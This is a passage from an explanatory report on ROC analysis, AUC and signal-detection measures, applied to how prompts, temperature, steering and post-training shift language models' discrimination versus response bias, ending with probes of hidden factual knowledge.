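
An AUC from seven answers is not worth much. To find out how much a measured AUC would vary from one sample of cases to another, Hanley and McNeil used the known standard error of the Wilcoxon statistic. With m right answers, n wrong ones and a true area of θ, it is

SE = √{[θ(1 − θ) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − θ²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − θ²)] / (mn)}.

Q₁ is the chance that two random right answers both outscore one random wrong answer, and Q₂ is the chance that one random right answer outscores two random wrong ones. Both depend only slightly on the shapes of the score distributions, so Hanley and McNeil suggest using the values for exponential distributions: Q₁ = θ/(2 − θ) and Q₂ = 2θ²/(1 + θ).

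For θ = 0.75 these are 0.600 and 0.643. With three right and four wrong answers, the standard error is 0.20, so an area of 0.75 is hard to tell from guessing. With 100 of each, the standard error is 0.034 and a 95% interval runs from about 0.68 to 0.82. Halving the standard error takes about four times as many answers.

*A Comparison of Parametric and Nonparametric Approaches to ROC Analysis* (Hajian-Tilaki, Hanley and colleagues, 1997) tested such estimates on simulated patients, with 1,000 data sets for each of many pairs of distributions. With 100 sick and 100 healthy patients, bell curves of equal width and a true area of 0.75, the measured AUC had a standard deviation of 0.033, close to the formula's value. When the curve for sick patients was three times as wide, the standard deviation rose to 0.037, which the formula slightly understates. The pair-counting AUC was almost unbiased throughout,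 even for skewed and two-humped distributions.

Comparing two judges takes more data. Hanley and McNeil calculate that each judge needs 176 true cases and 176 false ones for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true areas of 0.825 and 0.900. This assumes that each judge sees different cases. If both judges see the same cases, as two models taking the same test do, a paired analysis can detect the difference with fewer. The formula also treats the cases as independent, so it can understate the error when many answers come from a few questions.

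### Forced choice and d′

In a two-alternative forced-choice test, a judge sees one true and one false statement and picks the one it thinks is true. If the judge has no preference for either position, it is right as often as a random true statement outscores a random false one, so its proportion correct equals the AUC. Green and Swets gave this result in their 1966 textbook. Like the area proof, it doesn't require normally distributed scores, but it does assume that seeing two statements side by side leaves the evidence for each unchanged.

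If the evidence does follow bell curves of equal width, the formula for forced choice gives the area as well:

AUC = Φ(d′/√2).

A d′ of 1 gives an AUC of 0.76, a d′ of 2 gives 0.92 and a d′ of 3 gives 0.98. In the other direction, d′ = √2·z(AUC), so an AUC of 0.75 corresponds to a d′ of 0.95. When the curves have unequal widths, the same formula holds with d_a in place of d′.

Both tests measure the same quantity, but the rating test needs fewer images for similar precision. If the true AUC is 0.9, a forced-choice test needs 100 pairs, or 200 images, to reach a standard error of 0.03. Hanley and McNeil's reader came close to that by rating 109 images one at a time, because each rating counts in dozens of comparisons: 51 abnormal and 58 normal scans make 2,958 pairs. Unlike forced choice, ratings also yield the whole ROC curve.

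### Pooling questions and keeping them apart

Testers often have several answers to each of many questions, some right and some wrong. They can pool all the answers and calculate one AUC, or calculate an AUC within each question and average the results. The two can differ widely. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, give an example with two questions and ten answers to each:

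| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Score of every answer | AUC within the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Hard question | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0.5 |

The scores are useless for choosing among answers to the same question, since all ten tie, yet the pooled AUC is 0.9. In 81 of the 100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer is to the easy question and the wrong answer is to the hard one, so the right answer scores higher. Another 18 pairs are ties, and in the remaining pair the wrong answer scores higher. The pooled AUC shows that the judge can tell an easy question from a hard one.

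The opposite can also happen. Suppose there are ten questions, each with one right and one wrong answer, and the judge always scores the right one slightly higher. Scores differ much more between questions than within them. Every within-question AUC is then 1. Pooling the answers gives 100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The ten same-question pairs are in order, but the order of the other 90 depends only on which question draws higher scores, so half of them are out of order and the pooled AUC is 0.55.

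Comparisons between answers to different questions usually dominate a pooled AUC because they far outnumber comparisons within a question. With 100 questions and five right and five wrong answers to each, there are 250,000 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and only 2,500 of them, or 1%, come from the same question.

Zhou and colleagues average the AUC over questions that have both right and wrong answers, giving each question equal weight. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) uses a similar measure, the share of pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question in which the right answer gets the higher confidence. Comparing answers within each question matters because Zhou and colleagues found, in five language models answering hard mathematics and science questions, that the models' certainty about their next tokens was better at identifying the questions a model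 tended to get right than the right answers to a given question.

Someone choosing among several plans for the same task needs the within-question AUC. Pooling questions also limits how much response bias AUC can remove. Lowering every score by the same amount leaves the order intact, but lowering the scores on only some questions can change it. If training makes a model less willing to say "True" to any statement about pathogens, an AUC pooled over statements about pathogens and plants may fall even though the model orders the statements within each subject as well as before.

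### What AUC leaves out

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing all seven scores in the first example by ten leaves it at 0.75, even though the judge now gives its most convincing answer a 9% chance of being right. That judge is badly calibrated. When a judge is calibrated, about 80% of the statements to which it gives a probability of 0.8 are true. A measure of discrimination that doesn't depend on scale is useful because the confidence that models report is often on the wrong scale, and *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUC for that reason. But a user who has a single answer and its score, with nothing to compare them to, also needs the score to be calibrated.

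AUC also does not depend on base rates. Suppose 100 of 10,000 statements are true. Judge B, whose AUC is 0.93 under the equal-width model, accepts 85 of the true ones and about 1,525 of the false ones, so only about one in nineteen of the statements it accepts is true. Hanley and McNeil argue that a measure of discrimination should be kept as separate as possible from the mix of cases and the seriousness of errors, which are part of the decision. Testers can account for both when they choose a cut-off. AUC does depend on which false statements the test includes. Replacing obvious errors with plausible ones lowers it, even if the numbers of true and false statements stay the same.

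*The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* reports a complaint from medicine that patients don't arrive in pairs, one sick and one healthy, so doctors must judge each patient individually. The objection has less force when the task is to choose among candidates, although when the candidates are plans, it's possible that none of them works.

A more practical problem is that the area gives equal weight to every false-alarm rate from 0 to 1, including rates that nobody would accept. Two judges can therefore have the same AUC but be useful for different things. Judge D is certain of half the true statements and can't tell the rest from false ones. Its curve rises vertically to a hit rate of 50%, then runs in a straight line to the top right corner. Judge E can rule out half the false statements and can't tell the rest from true ones. Its curve runs in a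 straight line from the bottom left corner to a hit rate of 100% at a false-alarm rate of 50%. Both areas are 0.75, and the curves cross at a false-alarm rate of one third. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, D accepts 55% of the true statements and E only 20%. At 50%, D accepts 75% and E accepts all of them. Someone who can tolerate very few failed attempts would rather have D's help.

The ROC curves of real tests can also cross in this way. *Four overlooked errors in ROC analysis* cites two heart-tracing measures that both had an AUC of 0.74, although one could do better at low false-alarm rates and the other at high ones.

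The usual remedy is the partial AUC, the area over only the range of false-alarm rates that matters. Up to a rate of 10%, the area is 0.0525 for judge D and 0.01 for judge E, where guessing would give 0.005 and perfection 0.1. A formula by Donna McClish puts these on the familiar scale, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfection:

½[1 + (area − area for guessing) / (perfect area − area for guessing)].

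D then scores 0.75 and E 0.53. Restricting the range can reveal differences that the full area hides. *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* describes a study that compared how well a computer and radiologists told malignant from benign tumors on mammograms. Over the whole curve they did not differ significantly (p = 0.21), but over hit rates of at least 90% the computer did significantly better (p = 0.03). However, *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* warns that comparisons over a restricted range may lack statistical power and can depend heavily on the range chosen. Testers should therefore choose the range before they see the results.

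### Hand's criticism

Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, raised a deeper objection: AUC weighs errors differently for each judge. Let r be the cost of a miss divided by the combined cost of a miss and a false alarm. At a given cut-off, the expected loss is

r·P(T)·(1 − H) + (1 − r)·P(F)·FA.

Each r has a best cut-off, which gives the lowest loss for that r. Testers who don't know r could average these lowest losses over the values they think plausible. Hand proved that this average equals 2·P(T)·P(F)·(1 − AUC) if the weights on r come from the judge's own distribution of scores. But how bad a miss is depends on the problem, not on the judge's scores. Hand likens comparing judges by AUC to measuring one person in inches and another in centimeters, then calling the one with the larger number taller.

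Judges D and E, who have equal AUCs, show the effect. If half the statements are true, comparing them by AUC amounts to assessing D mainly as if a miss were twice as bad as a false alarm, and E mainly as if a false alarm were twice as bad as a miss. The two would not tie if either weighting were applied to both. E's loss would be half of D's if misses were twice as bad, and D's would be half of E's if false alarms were twice as bad.

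Hand's alternative, the H measure, uses the same weights on r for every judge. The default weights are symmetric and favor moderate values, so D and E would still tie. Testers who consider misses worse can shift the weights accordingly.

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that Hand's result depends on the optimistic assumption that everyone uses the best cut-off. They instead draw r at random between 0 and 1 and use the score of a random test case as the cut-off. The expected loss then falls linearly as AUC rises, and this relationship is the same for every judge. If half the cases are true, the loss is 3/4 for a completely reversed ranking and 1/4 for a perfect one. Even a perfect ranking has some expected loss because a random cut-off is often a bad one.

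*Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance* (Hand and Anagnostopoulos, 2021) accepts the derivation but calls its assumption unrealistic. Nobody screening for a disease that affects one person in two million would consider flagging 90% of the population, but the random cut-off makes that as likely as flagging 10%.

Both sides accept AUC as a measure of ranking. Flach and colleagues point out that the chance of ordering a random pair correctly means the same thing for every judge, and Hand and Anagnostopoulos call AUC a coherent measure of how well the scores separate the two classes. They disagree about using it to predict how much harm a judge's decisions will cause. A tester who wants to know whether a model can tell right answers from wrong ones can therefore use AUC despite Hand's objection. A developer choosing the score that triggers safeguards also has to weigh the harm of a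 miss against the harm of a false alarm, as doctors do with a measure called net benefit.

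## What moves a language model's answers: ability or bias

When experimenters change the rewards for a person's answers, the cut-off mostly moves while d′ mostly stays the same. Several studies from 2026 looked for the same pattern in language models. Models aren't rewarded for correct answers during a test, but users can tell a model to be careful, change its temperature, or switch to a version with different post-training. If such a change affects only response bias, testers can avoid the problem by measuring discrimination instead of accuracy, but if it also affects discrimination, correcting for bias won't recover the old score.

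The studies score different judgments: whether a request is safe, whether to act, who wrote a text, or whether the model's own answer is correct. Dangerous-capability tests mostly measure whether the model's answers are correct, and a model that reliably spots dangerous requests may still know little about how to carry them out.

### Instructions, stakes and base rates

Developers usually put a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's message. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, wrote 72 system prompts and gave them to 13 models along with the same requests. The eight kinds of prompt included ones that told the model to answer directly, refuse harmful requests, ask about unclear requests or offer a safe alternative. Each kind came in three degrees of clarity.

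The judgment scored here is whether a request is safe. Unsafe requests are the true cases and a refusal counts as "yes", so refusing an unsafe request is a hit and refusing a safe one is a false alarm. A lower c means that the model refuses more readily. Clearer prompts lowered c and left d′ almost unchanged:

| Clarity of the prompt | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|
| Names a priority, such as safety | 2.36 | 0.51 |
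| Also says when to apply it | 2.35 | 0.44 |
| Also says what to do in doubtful cases | 2.41 | 0.36 |

The average c was 0.55 under prompts that stressed answering and 0.30 under prompts that stressed refusing, and c was lower under the second kind for all 13 models. A model with a d′ of 2.37 would refuse 74% of unsafe requests and 4% of safe ones at a c of 0.55, and 81% and 7% at a c of 0.30.

Prompts had some effect on d′, which ranged from 2.25 (with prompts to rely on evidence) to 2.46 (with prompts that stressed answering). After allowing for the other factors, the kind of prompt explained about 29% of the remaining variation in c and 8% in d′.

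The evidence is weakest for the most capable models. Ten open models received 850 requests under each prompt, but GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro received only 28 to 30 because of the cost. Gupta and Tanwisuth also compared all 13 models on the same 28 requests, and prompts still affected c more than d′. But only eight of those requests were unsafe, so changing the reply to one of them moves the hit rate under that prompt by more than 12 percentage points. The d′ values of 4.08 for Gemini and 3.14 for Astra are therefore poor evidence that Gemini discriminates better.

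The scoring is also rough. An automated judge based on a small model classified the replies, and a human checker agreed with its final labels on only 72 of 105. The analysis counts every reply except a refusal as "no", including clarifying questions. So a prompt that leads a model to ask one instead of refusing will raise c, even if the model recognized the danger.

Stating the stakes in a prompt has a similar effect on other judgments. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) had GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 sort sentences into two classes, such as positive and negative, or spoken and written. When the prompt described one answer as high-risk, all three models shifted their criterion in the appropriate direction.

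*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) varied the base rate stated in the prompt, telling models that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. Six small open models, each tested before and after post-training, judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved the criterion toward "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both shares, so the criterion could not visibly move. d′ changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction.

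An ideal judge would raise the log-odds of "AI" by the same amount for every text:

ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = ln 16 ≈ 2.77.

Before post-training, the models raised them by only 0.18 to 1.40, much like people, who also adjust too little. After post-training, five of the six raised them by 3.67 to 10.93. The shift also depended on wording, falling from 10.65 to 5.61 in the post-trained Gemma 3 4B when the sentence gave the human share first. Testers can therefore predict the direction in which such a sentence will shift the answers, but not the size of the shift.

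### Equal accuracy, opposite habits

Even without special instructions, models differ in how readily they say yes. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent's decision whether to use a tool. On an existing test of when to call a tool, two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had nearly the same accuracy, 65% and 64%, when cases that needed the tool and cases that didn't were weighted equally. But gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it in most cases, including many where it should not have. Increasing how readily the models call the tool would therefore improve gemma's results but worsen Phi's.

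The criterion c depends on the mix of cases in a test, so values from different tests are hard to compare. Dong and colleagues therefore built a test called FLIPACT, in which a rule calculates the evidence for acting. Each question describes a situation and a tool, and asks whether using the tool would be wise. The situation has a value v, with 0 as the goal, and the tool changes it by an amount m. The evidence is how much closer the tool brings the situation to the goal:

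ΔU = |v| − |v + m|.

A very dry room has v = −2. A humidifier with m = 2 brings it to 0, so ΔU = 2 and the right answer is "Yes". An industrial dehumidifier with m = −3 brings it to −5, so ΔU = −3 and the right answer is "No". In a dangerously wet room, where v = 3, the right answers are reversed. To answer correctly, a model must consider the state of the room as well as what each tool does.

Dong and colleagues then fitted the curve σ(a(ΔU − τ)) to each model's share of "Yes" answers, where σ is the S-shaped function introduced earlier for test-takers' ability. The slope a measures discrimination. The criterion τ is the amount of evidence at which the curve crosses 50%, so a positive τ means the model is reluctant to say "Yes".

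Among 44 open models tested, the criterion τ could be estimated well for 21 with step-by-step reasoning turned off, and it was positive for 18 of those. Within a family of models, discrimination rose with size, but size did not determine the criterion. Two releases of Mistral-Small-24B have the same number of parameters, yet τ was +2.18 in one and −1.10 in the other. Someone who compared the releases only by how often they chose to act could mistake this change in bias for a change in ability.

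τ is less exact than it looks. It closely follows c divided by d′, so of two models with the same c, the one that discriminates less well gets a more extreme τ. For 9 of the 21 models, the share of "Yes" answers never reached 50%, so τ is the point where the fitted curve would cross that level. The models' answers depended on whether a tool helped but not on how much, and the models accepted slight overshoots that left the situation no better about as often as real improvements. τ also did not predict a model's c on the tool-calling test (correlation −0.01), so models do not seem to have a single level of caution across tasks.

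Dong and colleagues also moved the criterion directly, using a method called steering. They compared a model's internal activity when it answers "Yes" with its activity when it answers "No" to find a direction, then added some of that direction while the model ran, which made it more likely to act. In the more reluctant Mistral release, steering raised the share of cases in which the model called a tool from 37% to 55% and lowered the criterion, c, from 0.39 to −0.13, while accuracy fell by three points.

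The researchers then trained four models to imitate steered copies of themselves. In one of them, Qwen3-8B, τ fell from +2.33 to −2.11, while the slope changed only from 0.47 to 0.55. All four became more ready to act on every other test that the researchers could score. Discrimination changed little partly because the researchers chose steering strengths that kept it roughly constant. Five tests that were not part of the training give stronger evidence that it was preserved, since AUC changed by no more than 0.02 on any of them. By contrast, training on the correct answers raised the slope in all four models and brought τ close to zero.

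### Preferences for a word or a position

A model that often answers "No" to "Is using the tool wise?" may be reluctant to act, or it may just prefer the word "No". Dong and colleagues separated the two by also asking whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "No" meant acting. If t is the model's reluctance to act and b is its preference for "No", the original question gives a criterion of t + b and the reversed question gives t − b. For example, if a model's criteria are +4 and −3, then t = 0.5 and b = 3.5, so 3.5 of the 4 points of apparent caution on the original question come from its preference for "No".

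Of the 16 models tested this way, 4 fitted that description, with a b between 3 and 4 and a t within one unit of zero. The other 12 remained reluctant to act after the correction. In the training experiments, on tests with "Yes" and "No" answers, training a model only to favor "Yes" shifted its criterion at least as far as training it to imitate the steered copy. On the two tests without those words, imitation had the larger effect, so it did more than change the model's preference for "Yes".

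The order of the options can matter just as much. Laubrock found that before post-training, OLMo 2, an open model, called 89% of a set of short chat messages AI-written when the prompt listed the options in one order, and none when the order was reversed. Across models, changing the order moved c by 0.78 on average and d′ by 0.16. Laubrock therefore asked every question with the options in both orders and averaged the results.

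Large commercial models can also strongly favor one answer. In Laubrock's pilot work, four of them judged the same kind of chat messages under five different prompts. None correctly identified more than 16% of the AI-written messages under any prompt, so all four failed by their verdicts. But they also rated their confidence, and Claude Opus 4.6's ratings gave an AUC between 0.69 and 0.90, depending on the prompt. GPT-5.4-mini's gave 0.20 to 0.34, which means they tended to rank human-written messages as more likely to be AI-written than the ones that were. Opus had useful information that did not show in its verdicts, and the two models' low scores had different causes.

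### Why temperature is not just a bias

Temperature seems to affect only response bias, because changing it doesn't change the model's raw token scores. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this with three small models, each of which answered 8,000 factual questions at each of seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2.

The judgment being scored is whether the model's own answer is correct. The evidence for that judgment is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, so an answer made of likely tokens counts as confident.

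The AUC of these averages rose with temperature in all three models and on both sets of questions, by 0.07 to 0.15 in total, while accuracy fell. For Llama-3-8B without post-training, the AUC on one set rose from 0.75 to 0.86, and accuracy dropped from 59% to 34%. The criterion also moved, but a change in bias alone would have left the AUC the same.

A model can get more answers wrong and still have a higher AUC because the answers being judged are no longer the same. Suppose a model answers three questions with a single token each, and its less likely answers are all wrong:

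| Question | Most likely answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.9 |
| 2 | wrong | 0.8 |
| 3 | right | 0.7 |

At a temperature near zero, the model always gives its most likely answer and gets two of three questions right. If each answer's probability is its score, one right answer scores above the wrong one and the other scores below it, so the AUC is 0.5. When the model instead answers each question 100 times at a temperature of 1, it gives 160 right answers and 140 wrong ones, for an accuracy of 53%. But 60 of the wrong answers have a probability of at most 0.3, which is lower than that of any right answer. They are easy to tell from the right answers, so the AUC rises to 0.75. The probabilities in the table haven't changed, so the higher AUC doesn't reflect any gain in knowledge.

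AUCs for a model's own answers are therefore not comparable across temperatures. They also aren't comparable between two models that answer the same questions, because each model is judged on its own mistakes, and obvious mistakes are easier to detect.

Cacioli's measure of evidence also mixes correctness with fluency. The models usually scored correct answers from the answer key no higher than their own mistakes, which were phrased the way the models tend to write, but clearly higher than randomly chosen wrong answers. A human check found that the automatic grading had missed about 30% of correct answers. Cacioli argues that this affects every temperature equally, but it is hard to be sure because temperature changes the answers.

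Instructions to be cautious did not shift bias alone here either. They led two of the models to refuse 8% and 11% of the questions and lowered discrimination by 0.11 to 0.25, but hardly moved the criterion. Gupta and Tanwisuth found a much cleaner separation of ability from bias, but they scored the refusal itself as the judgment, whereas in Cacioli's experiment a refusal removes an answer from the set.

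### How well confidence tracks correctness

The AUC of a model's confidence ratings depends partly on how well the model does the task. Someone who can barely tell a positive sentence from a negative one has little information to base confidence on, however honestly they report it. Servajean and Servajean therefore recommend meta-d′, a measure from psychology. It is the d′ that an ideal judge would need on the task to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by the actual d′ gives the M-ratio. An M-ratio of 1 means the ratings use all the information behind the answers, and 0.7 means they reflect a d′ only 70% as large as the actual one.

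They applied it to the three models that sorted sentences, with 10,000 to 20,000 trials per task. All the M-ratios were between 0.5 and 1, so the confidence ratings were informative but didn't reflect all the information the models had used to answer. In one task, the models had to detect whether a "the" was missing from a sentence. GPT-5 was much better at this task than the other two models, with more than twice the d′ of either, but its lead in M-ratio was too small to show clearly that it was better at judging its own answers.

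Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, used the measure on factual questions. The study added a fourth small model to the earlier three, for 224,000 answers in all, and again scored whether log-probability tracks correctness. These are the results for one set of questions at a temperature of 1:

| Model | Accuracy | d′ | meta-d′ | M-ratio | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 43% | 1.60 | 1.36 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
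| Llama 3 8B, before post-training | 43% | 1.41 | 1.47 | 1.05 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 8B, after post-training | 54% | 1.39 | 1.36 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60% | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.05 | 0.75 |

Mistral has the highest AUC and the lowest M-ratio, while Gemma has the lowest AUC and ties for the highest M-ratio. Cacioli argues that the M-ratio is the better guide for a system that answers only when it is confident. If each model answers only the half of the questions it is most confident about, Gemma gets 77% right and Mistral 71%. But Gemma was also more accurate on the full set of questions. Answering only the confident half raised Gemma's accuracy by 17 points and Mistral's by 28, so Mistral's confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones, as its AUC suggests.

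The study's method of calculating the M-ratio is also a problem. In the sentence tasks, d′ comes from the models' answers and meta-d′ from separate confidence ratings, but here both come from log-probability. The d′ reflects how well a split at the median log-probability separates right answers from wrong ones. For Mistral, 83% of right answers and 26% of wrong ones are in the upper half. The meta-d′ uses finer divisions of the same log-probabilities. An M-ratio below 1 may therefore reflect the shapes of the distributions for right and wrong answers, which were especially unequal in width for Mistral, rather than poor self-knowledge.

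Between temperatures of 0.3 and 1, meta-d′ was nearly constant for Mistral and Gemma, while d′ rose for Mistral and fell for Gemma. Meta-d′ was not stable for Llama 3 before post-training. Temperature therefore has no single effect on meta-d′ that testers could subtract.

None of these measures shows how much a model knows. Mistral and the untrained Llama have the two highest d′ values in the table but the two lowest accuracies. A model that answers one question in ten correctly has an AUC of 1 if it is confident only about its correct answers.

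### What post-training changes

Post-training teaches a model to refuse, so it might mainly affect bias. Cacioli's first study fits this idea, because the two versions of Llama 3 distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones almost equally well (a difference of 0.06), but their criteria differed by 0.48. This result comes from one pair of small models, and each version was judged on its own answers.

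Laubrock tested each model before and after post-training on the same texts, and found larger effects on discrimination. Laubrock asked each model whether a person or an AI had written a chat message, a newspaper passage or a textbook summary. The score was the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers, so d′ did not depend on a cut-off. Post-training lowered d′ in 14 of 18 comparisons, and the average change across the six models was −0.34. The change varied a good deal, and only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decrease under all three versions of the prompt.

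Some of the answers were reliably worse than chance. Qwen3 8B had a d′ of −0.36 on the newspaper passages before post-training and −1.01 afterwards, so it tended to rate human writing as more AI-like than AI writing. A general preference for one answer can't produce a negative d′, as the earlier example of judge C showed. Yet the models contained information that they did not use properly in their answers. Probes trained on their internal activity separated the texts well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for the chat messages, 2.66 for the newspaper passages and 3.70 for the summaries.

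The reversal could occur because a model applies the same fixed cues for AI writing to every text, even if it isn't identifying the source correctly and reporting the opposite. In several models, a probe trained on newspaper passages made the same mistake and ranked the chat messages backwards, because features typical of AI writing in the newspaper passages were typical of human writing in the chat messages.

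To find out where post-training changed the model's processing, Laubrock copied internal activity between versions of the same model. On the textbook summaries, an open model called Apertus had a d′ of 0.43 before post-training and −0.04 after the first stage of post-training. Halfway through the network, copying the original version's activity into the later version left d′ near zero (−0.11) when done at the words of the text, but raised it to 0.41 when done at the question after the text. At that depth, post-training had mostly changed how the model used the text to answer. In earlier layers, activity at the words of the text also contributed to the difference between versions.

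Post-training had the opposite effect on negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". The task here is to judge whether the statement is true, and the highest d′ the test can measure is 4.54.

| Model | Probe, before | Answers, before | Answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
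| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

Before post-training, Apertus and OLMo 2 seem to have answered according to whether the city and country belonged together, regardless of the "not". Post-training largely fixed this. It barely improved OLMo 2's performance on plain statements about a variety of facts, where d′ rose from 1.79 to 1.84. The probe had reached only 2.15 on those statements, so there was less unused information for post-training to bring out.

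Laubrock then tested whether the training examples could cause such changes. Adding about 2,000 correctly labeled news articles to the training of OLMo 2 gave it a d′ of 4.28 on new articles of the same kind, compared with −0.30 after the same training without them. On the chat messages, however, the added articles lowered d′ from 0.04 to −0.58, which means the model tended to reverse the labels.

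These experiments used only models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. The texts in the authorship test are not public, and the newspaper passages came from only 14 articles. In 23 of 36 conditions, the model gave the same verdict on more than 95% of the texts, so the d′ values describe a graded preference that someone reading the verdicts would not see. Simple word counts separated the texts as well as the probes did, so separating them required no deep understanding.

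### When the separation holds

Discrimination and bias are best separated when the tester supplies what the model judges and keeps it fixed. The experiments with prompts, base rates and steering used the same requests, texts and situations before and after each change, and the criterion moved much more than discrimination (d′). But d′ still drifted by 0.1 or 0.2, so a difference of that size between models given different prompts is weak evidence that their discrimination differs.

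It breaks down when the model produces the answers that are then judged, because a change in temperature or caution also changes which answers there are. The remedy is to generate a set of answers once, store it, and have the model judge the same answers under every setting. In that case temperature does no harm to the ranking. If z₁ and z₂ are the raw scores of the tokens "True" and "False", the odds of "True" are

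exp((z₁ − z₂)/T).

Raising the temperature T brings all the odds closer to even but doesn't change their order, so the AUC stays the same. This holds only if the model gives its verdict immediately. If it writes out its reasoning first, temperature affects the reasoning too, and the verdict may rest on different evidence each time.

Post-training can affect more than bias even when the answers are kept fixed, as the authorship results show, but fixing the answers lets a developer test for this. The developer can give the same stored answers to a helpful-only model and to the version trained to refuse, compare their graded scores, and calculate the AUC separately for each question or subject. If the AUCs match, the refusal training probably changed only how readily the model answers "True". If the refusal-trained model's AUC is lower, the training has also affected how the model uses its knowledge,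 and moving the cut-off will not undo that.

These studies used requests from safety tests, household tools, trivia and the authorship of texts, and have not yet made this comparison for dangerous knowledge. System prompts barely affect how well a model recognizes an unsafe request, but this is no evidence that they leave its answers about pathogens equally accurate.

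## Recognising a right answer and producing one

A model that judges a stored set of answers gets a recognition score, which doesn't show whether the model could have written those answers itself. Researchers call the difference between the two abilities the generation–verification gap. The gap is hard to measure because guessing earns 50% on an evenly mixed true-or-false test and almost nothing on an open question. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) therefore counts only the accuracy that guessing can't explain. If a share α of the statements is false, a judge can score max(α, 1 − α) by giving the same verdict every time, so the paper subtracts this amount from the judge's accuracy. For example, if 90% of the statements are false, a judge that is right 90% of the time has shown no ability.

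Davidson and colleagues also distinguish three kinds of gap between recognising an answer and producing one. The first concerns facts. People often recognise a name on a list that they couldn't recall unaided, and language models can do the same. The second concerns problems whose answers are easy to check, such as a sudoku or a program that must pass a test. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes a solution to such a problem as a path of deductions. The solver has to find a whole path from the premises to the conclusion, while the checker only has to confirm that each step of a given path is valid. The third concerns quality. A reader can prefer the better of two sonnets without being able to write either, and there is no answer key. A long technical task can involve all three, since the model may have to remember the properties of a material, write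 code that runs and choose the better of two designs.

### Hidden knowledge

The most detailed study of the factual gap is by Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. They define how well a model knows the answer to a question as the share of pairs, each made up of one right and one wrong answer, in which the right answer gets the higher score:

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

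This is the AUC within a single question, except that a tie counts as zero instead of half. A stricter measure, K*, is 1 if every pair is in order and 0 otherwise.

K depends on where the scores come from. Three of the scores use only the model's output probabilities: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for the answer's length, and the probability that the model calls the answer correct when shown it. The fourth comes from a probe that reads the model's internal activity while the model processes the question and answer. If the probe gives a higher K than all three others, Gekhman and colleagues say the model has hidden knowledge.

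The researchers tested three small open models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, on about 1,700 questions that asked for a person's spouse, a product's maker, a musician's record label or a book's author. These answers are hard to guess. Each model answered each question 1,000 times at a temperature of 1, and another language model graded the answers against a key. For 64% of the questions, the answer in the key was not among the 1,000, so the researchers added it.

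One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. Gemma's answers, including the added one, got these scores:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Adjusted for length | Probability of calling it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
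| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs. By generation probability, "Volvo" ranks above every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" ranks above none, so K is 3/8. Adjusting for length moves "BMW Group" just above "Volvo", which lowers K to 2/8. When Gemma judges the answers, "Volvo Buses" ranks above three wrong ones and ties with "BMW Group", while "Volvo" ranks above two, so K is 5/8. The AUC would be 5.5/8 because it counts a tie as half. The probe ranks the right answer higher in all eight pairs.

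With a cut-off of 0.5, the probe would still reject both right answers. A random order would put the two right answers on top one time in 15, so a perfect K on this question alone is weak evidence of knowledge.

Across the full set of questions, however, the probe's average K was higher than that of any other score for all three models and all four kinds of question. It was on average 40% higher than that of the next-best score (for example, 0.7 rather than 0.5). The advantage was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama. In a smaller experiment on a larger model, Qwen3-32B, with 200 answers per question, it was 12.5%.

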